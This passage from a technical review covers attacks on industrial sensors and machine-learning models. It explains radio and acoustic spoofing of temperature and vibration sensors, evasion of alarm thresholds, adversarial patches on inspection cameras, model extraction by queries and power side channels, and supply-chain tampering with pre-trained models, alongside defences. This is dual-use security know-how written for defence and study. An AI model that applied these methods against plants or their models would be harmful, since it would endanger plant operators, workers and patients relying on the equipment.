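A typical sensor has four parts. The transducer turns heat, pressure or movement into a small voltage, and the amplifier enlarges it. The filter removes changes that are too fast to come from the measured quantity. The analogue-to-digital converter then samples the voltage at intervals and converts each sample to a number.

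Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, describe this chain as a series of functions. Write *xᵢ* for the signal entering part *i*, *nᵢ* for the noise there and *fᵢ* for what the part does to them:

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

An attacker adds a signal *aᵢ* to a part's input *nᵢ*, so the part works on *nᵢ* + *aᵢ*. No part checks its input, so the error passes down the chain. The attacker has to get the signal into the chain and, in most cases, make it look like a measurement.

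An attacker's signal can enter a sensor through the transducer, as when sound shakes the moving mass inside an accelerometer. It can also enter behind the transducer, for example through the wire between a temperature probe and its amplifier, which acts as an antenna. Some routes are hard to foresee. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions pressure sensors that give false readings under laser light, although nobody designed them to respond to light.

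Radio waves and audible sound get through the filter because the other parts can turn a fast signal into a slow one. The filter should otherwise remove them, since they vary much faster than a tank level or a boiler temperature.

Suppose an amplifier is slightly nonlinear and turns an input x into x + 0.1x². Interference that jumps between +1 and −1 averages zero, but the output jumps between 1.1 and −0.9 and averages 0.1. The filter removes the jumps and keeps the 0.1, which looks exactly like a slightly higher temperature. Engineers call this rectification. If the interference doubles, the output jumps between 2.4 and −1.6, and the offset quadruples to 0.4. An amplifier can also produce an offset when a signal exceeds its range and the amplifier clips, or cuts off, the peaks on one side more than on the other.

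The converter is also vulnerable to aliasing. If the interference completes a whole number of cycles between consecutive samples, every sample is taken at the same point in the cycle, and a rapid vibration looks like a constant value. A filter in front of the converter should prevent this, but real filters only weaken frequencies near their cutoff rather than remove them.

Yan and colleagues leave out attacks that change the measured quantity itself, such as pointing a hairdryer at a thermocouple. These attacks still threaten a plant, but better electronics won't help because the thermocouple is correctly measuring the temperature around it.

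### False temperatures

Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Trick or Heat?*, 2019) used rectification to falsify temperature readings from a distance, with a transmitter about as powerful as a hand-held two-way radio. The table gives the largest errors they produced in five of the devices they tested.

| Device | Largest false rise at 10 cm | Largest false fall at 10 cm | Greatest distance for an error of 0.5 °C |
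|---|---|---|---|
| Infant incubator | 58.4 °C | 15.9 °C | 5.8 m |
| Laboratory thermometer | 37 °C | 22 °C | 3.4 m |
| Laboratory oven | 42.4 °C | 2.8 °C | 3.3 m |
| Metal test chamber | 3.4 °C | 2.9 °C | 0.3 m |
| 3D printer extruder | 10 °C | none reported | 0.25 m |

Some of the distances are estimates, because the room was too small to measure them. In theory the error falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance should cut it to a quarter. The incubator's false rise only halved, from 8.5 degrees at 1 metre to 4.2 degrees at 2 metres. The 5.8 metres in the table was calculated from the 2-metre value using the theory, so the real reach may well be different.

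When the skin sensor's false readings were too high, the incubator's controller let the cabin cool from 36 to 29 degrees, and when they were too low, it heated the cabin to 38.5 degrees in less than ten minutes. An alarm should sound if the reading is more than one degree from the set temperature, but an attacker can avoid triggering it by increasing the interference slowly enough for the controller to keep the reading within that range. Attackers can evade fixed alarm thresholds on process data in the same way.

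The attacker needs some preparation, because each device responds to different signals and someone has to watch its display or indicator lights at first to see which signals work.

None of the devices tested was a temperature transmitter from a process plant. Tu and colleagues note that high-precision instruments contain extra isolation and filtering, which would make the attack harder. But they also found that external probes and their wiring usually make a device more susceptible, and plants have many such probes. Results varied even among devices with resistance sensors. One circuit with a platinum resistance sensor showed no stable error under radio interference, while interference from 2 metres away made a consumer controller with a resistance sensor read up to 32.9 degrees too high. The experiments show that radio interference can cause false readings in ordinary temperature electronics,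 but the size of the error it would cause on a boiler remains unknown.

### False vibration

Maintenance models often look for signs of faults in a machine's vibration, which small accelerometers can measure. Inside the accelerometer chip, a tiny mass hangs on springs, and its displacement gives the acceleration. Sound at the mass's natural frequency also moves it.

In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested two specimens each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They hung a loudspeaker 10 centimetres above each sensor and ran it near full volume. Fifteen models gave fluctuating false readings and 13 gave nearly constant ones; some gave both. The largest error was 7.9 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. The models' typical uses ranged from phones and fitness trackers to medical devices and cars. One model whose typical uses include industrial ones was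 off by up to 1.2 g. Five automotive models from a single manufacturer had errors of at most 0.15 g.

Both specimens of each model behaved identically, so an attacker could buy one and practise on it.

How long the attacker could control the output depended on which component was at fault. If the filter let the vibration through, the attacker had to exploit aliasing and stay synchronised with the converter's sampling. That worked for one or two seconds on digital sensors and for up to 30 seconds on some analogue ones. If the amplifier clipped the signal, the value was already false before it was sampled, so the attacker could maintain it indefinitely.

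Trippel and colleagues' results suggest that a false vibration would add to the true one in a machine monitor, though they did not attack one. Faking a failing bearing should therefore be fairly easy, since any extra vibration at the right rate will do. Hiding a real fault is much harder, because the false signal has to fall whenever the true one rises, by the same amount and at the same moment.

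### How close an attacker has to be

Demonstrated radio attacks have often had a shorter range than attacks using sound or light, although radio interference has the longer range in theory, according to the 2019 taxonomy. Xiao and colleagues found that many radio attacks worked only within 10 centimetres, often with bulky equipment costing more than $10,000. Sound reached motion sensors from up to 7.7 metres away. Lasers reached microphones from 25 metres, but the attacker had to mount the laser firmly and keep it aimed at a very small target.

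Several attacks that sent interference along a cable worked from more than 10 metres away. A plant has long cables and many instruments on shared power supplies, so this route probably deserves more attention than a transmitter outside the fence. Xiao and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to choose conditions in which their attacks succeed.

A feedback controller offers some protection against crude interference because it hardly responds to very fast fluctuations, whether they come from an attack or ordinary noise. A steady false offset is worse because the controller corrects for it, which moves the real process away from its set point.

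All these attacks depend on unintended flaws, but a supplier could also add one deliberately. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes hidden analogue circuitry that someone adds to a sensor before delivery and later activates with a chosen external physical signal. Its tests covered 14 sensors based on six measuring principles. A buyer who checks only the sensor's accuracy would have no reason to send the activating signal.

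### When the picture is accurate and the model is wrong

Factories use cameras to find defects, sort products and keep people away from moving machinery. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) lists a classifier for ceramic pieces that reached 98 percent accuracy in a stoneware factory. On a line that makes 10,000 pieces a day, a classifier with that accuracy would mislabel about 200 even without an attack. A few defective pieces that an attacker got past the model would be hard to notice among those errors.

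A strong light can blind such a camera. Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, it cannot register anything brighter, so neither a model nor a person can recover the detail at that spot from the picture. This is a false measurement, like the false temperatures above.

An adversarial perturbation targets the model instead. A very simple defect detector might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, add up the results and reject the part if the total is too high. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by two grey levels out of 255 in whichever direction lowers the total, which then falls by 10,000 × 0.001 × 2, or 20. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.2. Neural networks are far more complicated, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the method to work.

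A patch is a small area that the attacker changes as much as they like, for example with a printed sticker. It is visible, but a person looking at the part would still recognise a scratch beside it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) treats defences against patches separately from defences against imperceptible changes.

Asking what else would be affected usually distinguishes a false measurement from deception of a model. Interference corrupts the reading for everything that uses the sensor, including an alarm with a fixed limit and no machine learning. A perturbation or patch deceives the model it was made for, and sometimes similar models. The remedies differ because retraining the model cannot restore what a blinded camera never recorded, and shielding the camera does not stop a sticker from deceiving the model. Xiao and colleagues make the same distinction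 and exclude printed adversarial objects from their review because those objects do not exploit a flaw in the sensor.

Some attacks combine sensor interference with an attack on the model. Xiao and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers adjusted the interference until the resulting image or sound exploited an error in a particular model, or used the distortion as the trigger for a backdoor. Without such tuning, a learned model can make interference less useful to an attacker. Limited corruption may not change the model's output, and an attacker who can only add streaks or noise will struggle to produce one specific wrong answer.

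### Image files and real parts

Research on visual anomaly detection relies heavily on MVTec-AD, a public set of photographs of industrial objects and materials. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen defective part a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The best detectors exceed 99.9 percent on MVTec-AD, but *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) questions whether such scores reflect real factory conditions and adds tests on four harder real-world datasets.

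A high score on ordinary pictures also doesn't show how well a detector works on pictures an attacker has altered. *PatchGuard* (2025) proposes a detector meant to withstand such changes, partly by using artificial defects. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) addresses the same problem in detectors that learn from only a few pictures of good parts.

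Research of this kind usually tests attacks by changing image files. To do this in a factory, an attacker would need access to the images between the camera and the model, most likely on the inspection computer. An intruder with that access could more easily send the model an old picture of a good part or overwrite its result. Such tests can show how fragile a model is, but they provide little evidence of whether a mark on a real part would get that part through inspection.

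An adversarial pattern on a real part must still show up in the camera's image to work. Suppose a camera with 2,000 pixels across views a strip of conveyor 200 millimetres wide, so each pixel covers 0.1 millimetres. If the part moves 0.3 millimetres during the exposure, each pixel averages over about three pixel widths, and a pattern that varies from one pixel to the next largely disappears. Printing errors and surface texture blur it further. A sticker 10 millimetres square still covers 100 by 100 pixels, so a patch is much more likely to work than a faint perturbation.

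The fixed set-up of an inspection station helps both attackers and defenders. The lighting, distance and camera angle hardly change, so an attacker needs a patch that works for only one view, whereas a patch on a road would have to work in sun and rain and from many directions. But the fixed view also lets the defender know exactly what a good part should look like, and a sticker on a bare metal casting is itself an anomaly. Attacks are harder when parts arrive at random angles or a hood keeps out stray light.

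Sorting plants are more exposed because labels and printing are normal there and outsiders supply the material. A supplier who benefits when poor material is accepted can also take their time preparing it.

The view varies more for cameras that protect workers. A printed patch on clothing that spans 200 pixels at 2 metres spans only about 40 at 10 metres, and it folds and turns with the wearer. This makes it hard for an attacker to design one pattern that works everywhere the camera covers. However, a worker could be hurt if the camera fails just once, and a printed jacket is unlikely to look suspicious.

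Physical experiments have produced false measurements in real devices, though mainly in laboratory and consumer devices rather than industrial equipment. Research on attacks against industrial vision models mainly uses image files.

### Protecting the measurement

The temperature experiments suggest that shielding keeps out a good deal of interference. The metal test chamber, which Tu and colleagues call well shielded, misread by half a degree only when the transmitter was within 30 centimetres. The poorly shielded consumer controller was off by more than 30 degrees at 2 metres. These devices differ in other ways too, so shielding may not explain the whole gap. Shielding is also never complete, because equipment needs openings for displays, buttons, cables and air. Many industrial probes have to be grounded, and if the shield is grounded as well, a current can flow between the two connections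 and carry the interference into the amplifier.

A filter has to come before the part that converts the interference. Once the amplifier has turned a radio signal into a steady offset, a later filter cannot distinguish that offset from a real temperature. It may also remove the remaining fast signal, which was the only trace of the attack. Ordinary electromagnetic compatibility tests don't show whether the filters are adequate because, as Xiao and colleagues note, the tests cover only certain frequency ranges.

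Changing the sampling times can defeat aliasing. In one version that Trippel and colleagues tested, the converter takes two samples half a cycle of the interference apart and averages them. If the true value is 10 and the interference adds 3 to one sample, it subtracts 3 from the other, so the samples are 13 and 7 and the average is 10. Random sampling times work similarly over more samples. Both methods reduced the false signal on two analogue accelerometers, and both need only a software change where software controls the sampling. But if the amplifier has already turned the interference into a constant 3, both samples are 13 and so is the average. Changing the sampling times would therefore not be enough for the 13 of the 20 models that had this flaw.

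A plant can also detect the interference directly. Tu and colleagues built a small receiver that sits beside the temperature circuit and detected an attacking signal from 3 metres away. Xiao and colleagues mention a dummy sensor, a circuit that picks up interference like the real one but does not respond to the measured quantity, so any change in its output is suspect. The plant then has to decide how to respond to a warning, because if it shuts down automatically, an attacker can stop production just by switching on a transmitter.

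Extra sensors help only if the same interference doesn't reach them all. In the metal test chamber, the interference shifted the readings of two thermocouples in much the same way at the same time, even though they were in different places and one was behind an internal metal panel. A signal on a shared power line can reach every sensor connected to it. A second sensor should therefore have its own cable and power supply and use a different physical principle. A float switch, for example, has no amplifier for the interference to affect.

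The effect of a false reading also depends on how the plant combines its sensor readings. Many systems give more weight to the more precise sensor. If one thermometer has a typical error of 0.1 degrees and another of 1 degree, the standard weighting gives the precise one about 99 percent of the influence. A false shift of 10 degrees in the precise thermometer then moves the combined value by 9.9 degrees, so the second thermometer offers almost no protection. Xiao and colleagues cite attacks on navigation systems that succeeded by falsifying the one sensor that dominated the result. Taking the median of three independent sensors would exclude a single false reading, however large.

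The balance equations described earlier for process data should be particularly useful for detecting this kind of interference. An attacker who uses sound or radio waves usually reaches only a few sensors and controls them imprecisely, so the false values are unlikely to agree with the other readings.

An inspection sensor that works on a different principle from the camera can measure shape instead of appearance. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) explains that cameras pick up irregularities in texture, while laser scanners and depth sensors measure geometry. If a flat printed patch hides a dent from the camera's model, the dent still shows in the depth measurement. The patch would still hide a stain or a wrong colour, because those have no depth to measure.

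## Extracting a process model and what it reveals

The most effective attacks on detectors assumed the attacker already had a copy of the model. An attacker can get one by stealing the model file, by reconstructing the model from its outputs, or by measuring the power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions of the device that runs it. A competitor might also want a copy for what it reveals about the process.

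### Three routes to a copy

An attacker can steal a model by copying its file, which requires no mathematics. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) lists malicious insiders and break-ins at the server that hosts the model among the classic ways to steal one. The thief gets the exact weights, and probably also the scaling of each input and the alarm threshold, because the software needs them to run the model. An intruder who already has access to an engineer's workstation would have little reason to try a harder method.

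*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) reserves the term "extraction" for attacks that work without the model file. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records its outputs and trains a surrogate model on the pairs. The surrogate can have a different structure from the original. For example, a neural network can imitate a decision tree. An attacker can also measure the hardware that runs the model, which requires getting close to the device but can work even when the attacker cannot see the model's outputs.

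Copies of a model differ in how closely they match the original, and the strictest match, exact recovery, means identical weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why an attacker who sees only the outputs of a common neural network cannot achieve this. Doubling the weights that lead into a hidden unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged, so many sets of weights fit the same outputs. The best an attacker can do is build a copy that gives the same output for every possible input, which is exact recovery for practical purposes.

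A copy of a model can have high fidelity, meaning it matches the model's outputs, or high accuracy, meaning it matches the true values. Suppose the true moisture of a dried powder is 11.2 percent and the plant's soft sensor estimates 11.0. A high-fidelity copy also estimates 11.0, while a high-accuracy copy estimates 11.2. A competitor who wants a good soft sensor prefers accuracy, but an attacker who wants to predict how the plant's model will respond needs a copy that reproduces its mistakes too.

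### Four answers are enough for a simple soft sensor

Suppose this soft sensor uses the feed rate x₁, the air temperature x₂ and the humidity of the outside air x₃, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker knows that the model is linear but not its constant *b* or its weights *w*:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The attacker sets all the inputs to zero, then sets each one to 1 in turn.

| Feed rate | Air temperature | Outside humidity | Answer | Conclusion |
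|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | b = 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | w₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | w₂ = −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10.5 | w₃ = 0.5 |

The attacker now has the whole model, y = 10 + 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. A linear model with *d* inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so recovering it takes d + 1 queries, provided each query adds new information. The number is the same whether the plant trained the model on a week of records or ten years.

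Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this principle against commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, and much of the later research builds on their work. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them through the ordinary query interface. One type was logistic regression, which feeds the result of a linear formula into an S-shaped function to get a probability. Reversing that function reduces the attacker's problem to the linear case. In local tests on two-class models, an average of 41 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input tested. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits at Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

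### Why harder cases take more queries

Rounding to one decimal place would make no difference in the dryer example, because none of the four answers has more than one decimal place. If the soft sensor reports whole percentages, the last answer becomes 10 or 11, and the humidity weight appears to be 0 or 1. The attacker can then look for the inputs at which the rounded answer changes. With the other inputs at zero, it changes from 10 to 11 at a feed rate of 0.25 and from 11 to 12 at 0.75. An increase of 0.5 therefore adds one percentage point, so the weight is 2. Ten queries, each halving the search interval, locate such a point to within about 0.001. Four points determine the four unknowns, so the attacker needs about 40 queries instead of four.

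Restricted inputs can be a bigger obstacle. An attacker who only watches the plant cannot change the feed rate by itself. If operators always raise the air temperature in step with the feed rate, x₁ equals x₂, and the observer sees only

y = 10 + x₁ + 0.5x₃

The first two weights add up to 1, but they could be 2 and −1 or 5 and −4, and more records in which their two inputs move together won't determine which. Until a start-up or a fault moves the inputs separately, the copy may be right in ordinary operation but badly wrong in the unusual states that an attack would create.

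Non-linear models have more unknowns. If the effect of air temperature depends on the feed rate, the formula contains a term such as x₁x₂, which is zero in all four queries. Including every square and pairwise product of the three inputs raises the number of unknowns from 4 to 10, and even a small neural network has hundreds or thousands. The next table gives results from Tramèr and colleagues, whose neural networks had 20 hidden units.

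| Model | Content of each answer | Queries | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | Probability | 41 on average | 100% |
| Two-class logistic regression | Class only | 827 on average | Over 99% |
| Neural network | Probabilities | 5,410 on average | Over 99.9% |
| Neural network | Class only | 108,200 on average | 99.2% |
| Regression tree with 49 end points | Predicted number and confidence | 1,788 | 100% |

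Withholding the probabilities multiplied the number of queries by about 20 for both types of model. The regression tree is the closest to a soft sensor because it predicts a number. Each of its end points has its own output value, so the output identifies the end point that the input reached. The attack on it needed 5,966 queries when every input had to have a value, but 1,788 when the attacker could leave some blank. Sensors in plants drop out, and a model that tolerates missing readings may be open to the same shortcut.

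There is no general upper limit on the number of queries needed to copy a model. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a network can respond only in a tiny part of the input space, which the attacker then has to find. If each input can take 256 values, a network only nine units wide can require on the order of 256³ queries, or nearly 17 million. Such networks are worst cases, and a smooth process model is probably much easier to copy. For models in between, current theory is insufficient to quantify how extractable they are, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025).

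Exact recovery has advanced furthest on small networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) produced some copies whose outputs differed from the original's by less than 10⁻¹³ on all but about one input in a billion. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods typically need 64-bit arithmetic and relatively small or simple networks, and do not work on the larger 16-bit image networks it studied. A soft sensor may well be small enough for these methods to work, so these limits protect inspection cameras better than process models.

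### Leaks from the hardware

Manufacturers increasingly run models on edge devices, small computers beside or inside the equipment, where an attacker may be able to measure their power use. The power a chip uses to store a number depends slightly on how many of the number's binary digits are ones, or how many digits change. Suppose a model multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If the weight is 5, the products are 5, 10 and 15, which contain two, two and four binary ones. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 6 and 9, which contain two each. A higher power reading on the third input would suggest that the weight is 5. The attacker makes this comparison for every candidate weight over many power recordings, called traces.

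Qaiss and colleagues simulated the attack under ideal conditions, with no measurement noise. They compared extracting working copies of image networks with an attack on the AES cipher.

| Target | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|
| AES encryption key | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple image network, 8 layers | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 image network, 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 image network, 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

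Exact recovery was much harder and sometimes took more than 150,000 traces, even for simple networks. One reason is rounding. 16-bit numbers near 8 are about 0.008 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8 again, and the attacker cannot tell the two apart from the power reading. Another reason is that data vary less in deeper layers, which leaves the attacker fewer differences to compare.

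With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. Recording that many from a process model that runs once a second would take about 116 days, unless the attacker has the device on a bench and can run it faster. Qaiss and colleagues say that fully recovering exact weights under realistic conditions remains an open problem. Simpler chips may be easier targets. Jagielski and colleagues cite an attack by Batina and colleagues that recovered a network from a microprocessor's power use, and many industrial devices use similar processors.

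An attacker can learn a network's structure more easily than its weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on a commercial accelerator in which each type of layer left a recognisable pattern in the power trace, and the execution time helped to show the layer's size. An attacker who doesn't have to guess the structure can train a surrogate more easily.

Distance also limits what an attacker can get. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used a probe close to the chip to extract parameters from a graphics processor's Tensor Cores, the units that do most of its machine-learning work. They also detected the processor's emissions through glass from 100 centimetres away, but this part of the study was exploratory, and they did not copy a model from that distance.

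An attacker may be able to extract a model without approaching the plant. *Digital Twin in Industries* (2024) describes extraction from systems that run the same model on several industrial devices. Someone could buy the same smart camera the plant uses and take measurements from it without time pressure. If the plant has retrained its camera on its own products, the purchased one will not contain what the plant added.

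### Operational knowledge in the copy

The soft sensor's weights describe how the dryer has behaved. Raising the feed rate from the bottom of its range to the top adds two points of moisture, while raising the air temperature across its range removes only one, so hotter air cannot fully compensate for a faster feed. If the stolen file also contains the scaling (for example, 0 means 80 degrees and 1 means 120), the thief knows the temperatures at which the plant runs. But the weights are associations in the plant's records, so they may misrepresent cause and effect where operators always change two settings together.

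A model's answers alone can also reveal normal ranges. By default, Amazon's service divided each numerical input into bins that held equal numbers of training records. The output changed when an input crossed a bin edge, so Tramèr and colleagues could locate the edges by searching for those changes. If a flow rate had four bins with edges at 40, 42 and 45 litres a minute, half of the training records would lie between 40 and 45.

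An anomaly detector also contains alarm limits. An attacker can locate one of MinMax's limits to within a thousandth of the range searched using ten queries answered with "alarm" or "no alarm". An autoencoder also captures relationships between variables. An attacker can give a copied autoencoder a rising tank level with the inlet closed and see from the residuals which readings do not fit together.

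Product recipes are harder to work out. A competitor can search the copy for settings that give the desired quality, but will usually find many combinations that do. For example, when the outside air is dry, a feed rate of 0.25 with the air at its coolest gives a moisture of 10.5 percent, and so does a feed rate of 0.5 with a temperature of 0.5. The competitor needs to know the plant's normal ranges to judge which combination the plant uses.

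Models can preserve production patterns after a plant has deleted the readings they were trained on. CISA and its partners classify temperatures, pressures and flow rates as short-lived data, but note that a model trained on them may store the information statistically for longer. If a plant deletes its readings after 90 days but keeps a model that predicts electricity demand for each hour of the week, anyone with the model can check the predicted demand for Saturday night and infer whether a shift usually works then.

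A digital twin, a virtual replica of a device or process that uses live and past data, may hold all this knowledge in one place. *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (2022) describes attackers who first put the twin into a harmful state and then use it to manipulate the physical system covertly. Keeping process knowledge secret does not stop every attacker, however, because replayed and constant readings, which can be produced without a model of the process, evaded most of the detectors tested in *No Need to Know Physics*.

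### Recovering training records is a different attack

A normal range summarises thousands of readings without disclosing any one of them, but two other attacks target individual records. In model inversion, an attacker chooses an output and searches for the input that produces it most strongly. In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and tests whether the model was trained on it. *A Survey on Digital Twins* (2023) lists both as threats to digital twins.

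Extracting a model first can reduce the number of queries needed for inversion. Earlier researchers needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face from a model that recognised 40 people, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues extracted the same model with 41,216 queries and then ran the inversion on their copy. The results looked the same as those from the original.

The inversion worked because each output stood for one person. The outputs of a plant's models are rarely so specific, and inverting a fault classifier would probably produce a typical bearing fault rather than the record of a particular one. Membership inference also seems less serious for pump data than for patient data, although it might confirm that a vendor had trained on a customer's batch records.

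Whether an attacker also gets the training data depends more on the type of model. The four numbers in the linear soft sensor cannot hold thousands of records, but the nearest-neighbour detector tested on SWaT data stores its training records to compare with new readings, so anyone who steals its file also gets those records. Tramèr and colleagues even recovered recognisable training images from the answers of a model that used training examples in its calculations.

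Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a model, which makes individual records harder to recover. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it does not prevent model extraction. A plant's operating range is often the information it needs to keep secret. A range computed from a million readings hardly depends on any one of them, so differential privacy could leave it almost intact.

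### Testing false inputs on a surrogate

An attacker with a surrogate can try a thousand false tank levels without setting off the plant's own alarm, then send the plant only one that passed. In Erba and colleagues' experiments, the attacker with a working copy of the detector hid anomalies better than the one with only recorded traffic.

The copy does not have to be perfect. Suppose the plant's alarm threshold is 0.2 and the copy's residuals are never wrong by more than 0.05. Any false reading with a residual below 0.15 on the copy will also pass at the plant. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and colleagues in which surrogate models were good enough for preparing misleading inputs even though they matched their targets on only about 80 percent of inputs.

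High agreement on ordinary data can also give the attacker false confidence. A surrogate trained on normal traffic may match the detector 99 percent of the time in normal operation but disagree with it in the rare states that matter. Jagielski and colleagues therefore measure fidelity on the data the attacker cares about, which for evasion means altered inputs.

An attacker can use a copied detector to predict alarms, but not how the plant will respond. The poisoning attacks on the simulated chemical plant required hundreds or thousands of simulated cases to predict shutdowns. A stolen digital twin could supply such cases if it is accurate far from normal operation, where its developers had the least data.

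### How exposed plant models are

Researchers have hardly tested extraction on industrial process models, and there appear to be no published experiments on soft sensors or digital twins. *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports a fairly similar experiment on a network that predicted numbers from air-quality data. The copy's output correlated strongly with the original's even when the attacker had little training data. Correlation is a lenient measure, because a copy that always gave twice the original's value would correlate perfectly.

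Research on physical systems makes similar assumptions about access or substitute models. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (2023) studies learned controllers and assumes that the attacker cannot choose the quality or quantity of the data. *A Black-Box Attack Algorithm Targeting Unlabeled Industrial AI Systems With Contrastive Learning*, by Duan, Xiao and colleagues, proposes a way to train a substitute for an industrial model with very few queries. For power grids, *Ensemble and Transfer Adversarial Attack on Smart Grid Demand-Response Mechanisms*, by Zhang and Sikdar, reports that existing attacks on false-data detectors need a substitute model. The query counts given earlier come from other fields and are only a rough guide to how many a plant's model would require.

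Outsiders can seldom query a plant's models. A soft sensor takes its inputs from the plant's own network and sends its result to an operator's screen, so nobody outside can submit the four queries in the example. Someone inside with enough access to submit them could probably copy the model file instead. Extraction through queries is therefore a minor threat to an isolated plant.

It is weaker against an intruder who can read the network traffic but has not reached the model's computer. A soft sensor that updates every second produces 86,400 input-output pairs a day. Most of them nearly repeat each other, as in the case where feed rate and temperature always moved together, but the intruder can wait for a change of product to collect more varied ones.

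It is weaker still when a vendor runs the model. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and advise operators to find out how vendors use their data, especially when they do so from the cloud or abroad. Anyone with a stolen login could query the vendor's model. If the vendor trained one model on data from several customers, each customer can legitimately query it and may learn something about the others. A break-in at the vendor could also expose the files of many plants.

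### Making extraction harder

Query limits work poorly for models that plants use constantly. A soft sensor that runs once a second makes 5,410 queries in about 90 minutes, which was enough to copy a small neural network in Tramèr and colleagues' tests. A limit low enough to prevent copying would also block the plant's normal use of the model. A vendor could instead compare each query with the plant's recent readings and refuse combinations the equipment cannot produce. This would block the four queries in the example, since a dryer would hardly ever have three inputs at their minimum values. It would not stop an attacker who records ordinary traffic.

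A soft sensor with a typical error of 0.3 points loses almost no useful information if its output is rounded to the nearest 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their extraction attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it was still far more efficient than attacks that saw only the class. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends returning only the class where possible, but a soft sensor has to return a number. *Securing AI Systems* also suggests combining several models, which Tramèr and colleagues expected to help but did not test.

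Explanations have the opposite effect. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes extraction attacks that use a model's explanations as well as its answers. If the dryer's soft sensor reported how much each input contributed, a single query with all inputs set to 1 would return contributions of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a total of 11.5, which is enough to reconstruct the whole model. CISA and its partners recommend explanations because they help operators check a model's output. A plant can follow that advice by showing explanations in the control room and omitting them from any external interface.

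Encryption protects a stored file and the traffic between plant and vendor, but not the model's answers to someone with a valid login. The protection usually ends when the device decrypts the weights to use them, and power measurements then become possible. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding protection against such measurements to Edge TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips for small devices.

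Watermarks make a model give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, so that its owner can recognise a copy. *Securing AI Systems* classes them as a way to prove theft afterwards rather than prevent it. They may help a vendor sue a competitor, but they don't help a plant whose attacker keeps the copy private. In a process model, the unusual answers are also deliberate errors, so developers have to make sure the secret inputs can never occur in operation.

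Local hosting removes the outside interface, and CISA and its partners advise operators to ask whether a vendor's product can run on site. However, with the model file and hardware in the plant, an insider can copy the file or take measurements from the hardware. If the model has to run in the cloud, the agencies recommend that the plant send data out without giving the service lasting access to the OT network. This makes it harder for an intruder at the vendor to reach the controllers, but the plant still doesn't control the exported readings or any model trained on them.

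## Compromised pre-trained models, data and software

A plant can keep intruders away from its historian and sensors and still install a model that someone altered before delivery. CISA and its partners describe three ways to obtain an AI system: buy a finished one, have a vendor adapt one, or build one in house. Even a team that builds its own normally starts from downloaded software, and often from a downloaded model. An attacker who tampers with the software or model doesn't have to break into the plant, because the plant's staff will install it themselves.

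### From a public dataset to the plant

The supply chain of a fictional monitor that warns of worn pump bearings begins with a university that publishes vibration recordings. A developer trains a general model on these and many other recordings and uploads it to a public repository as a pre-trained model. A software firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on a smaller set of pump data. The firm's program also uses open-source libraries, which use other libraries. An equipment vendor builds the program into a box, and an integrator connects the box to the plant's sensors and adjusts it to the local pumps. The vendor later sends updates.

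| Step | Who can alter it | What they can alter | What the next party can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | The publisher and contributors | Recordings and labels | The data themselves |
| Pre-trained model | The developer, or anyone with the developer's repository password | Weights, and any code in the model file | The file format and the accuracy on its own data |
| Fine-tuning | The software firm and its data suppliers | Training data and weights | Accuracy, and sometimes the data |
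| Libraries | The maintainers, or anyone with their credentials | Any code that the program runs | The public source code, if the package matches it |
| Equipment vendor | Its developers and whoever controls its update server | The whole program, now or in a later update | Mostly how the product behaves |
| Integrator | Its engineers, often with remote access | Alarm thresholds, sensor connections and training on plant data | The settings, and alarms during a test |

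An attacker near the top of the table can reach many plants but knows little about any of them, and later training may weaken what they inserted. An attacker at an integrator reaches fewer plants but knows their sensors and alarm limits. They could hide the same event by raising an alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.4, without attacking the model.

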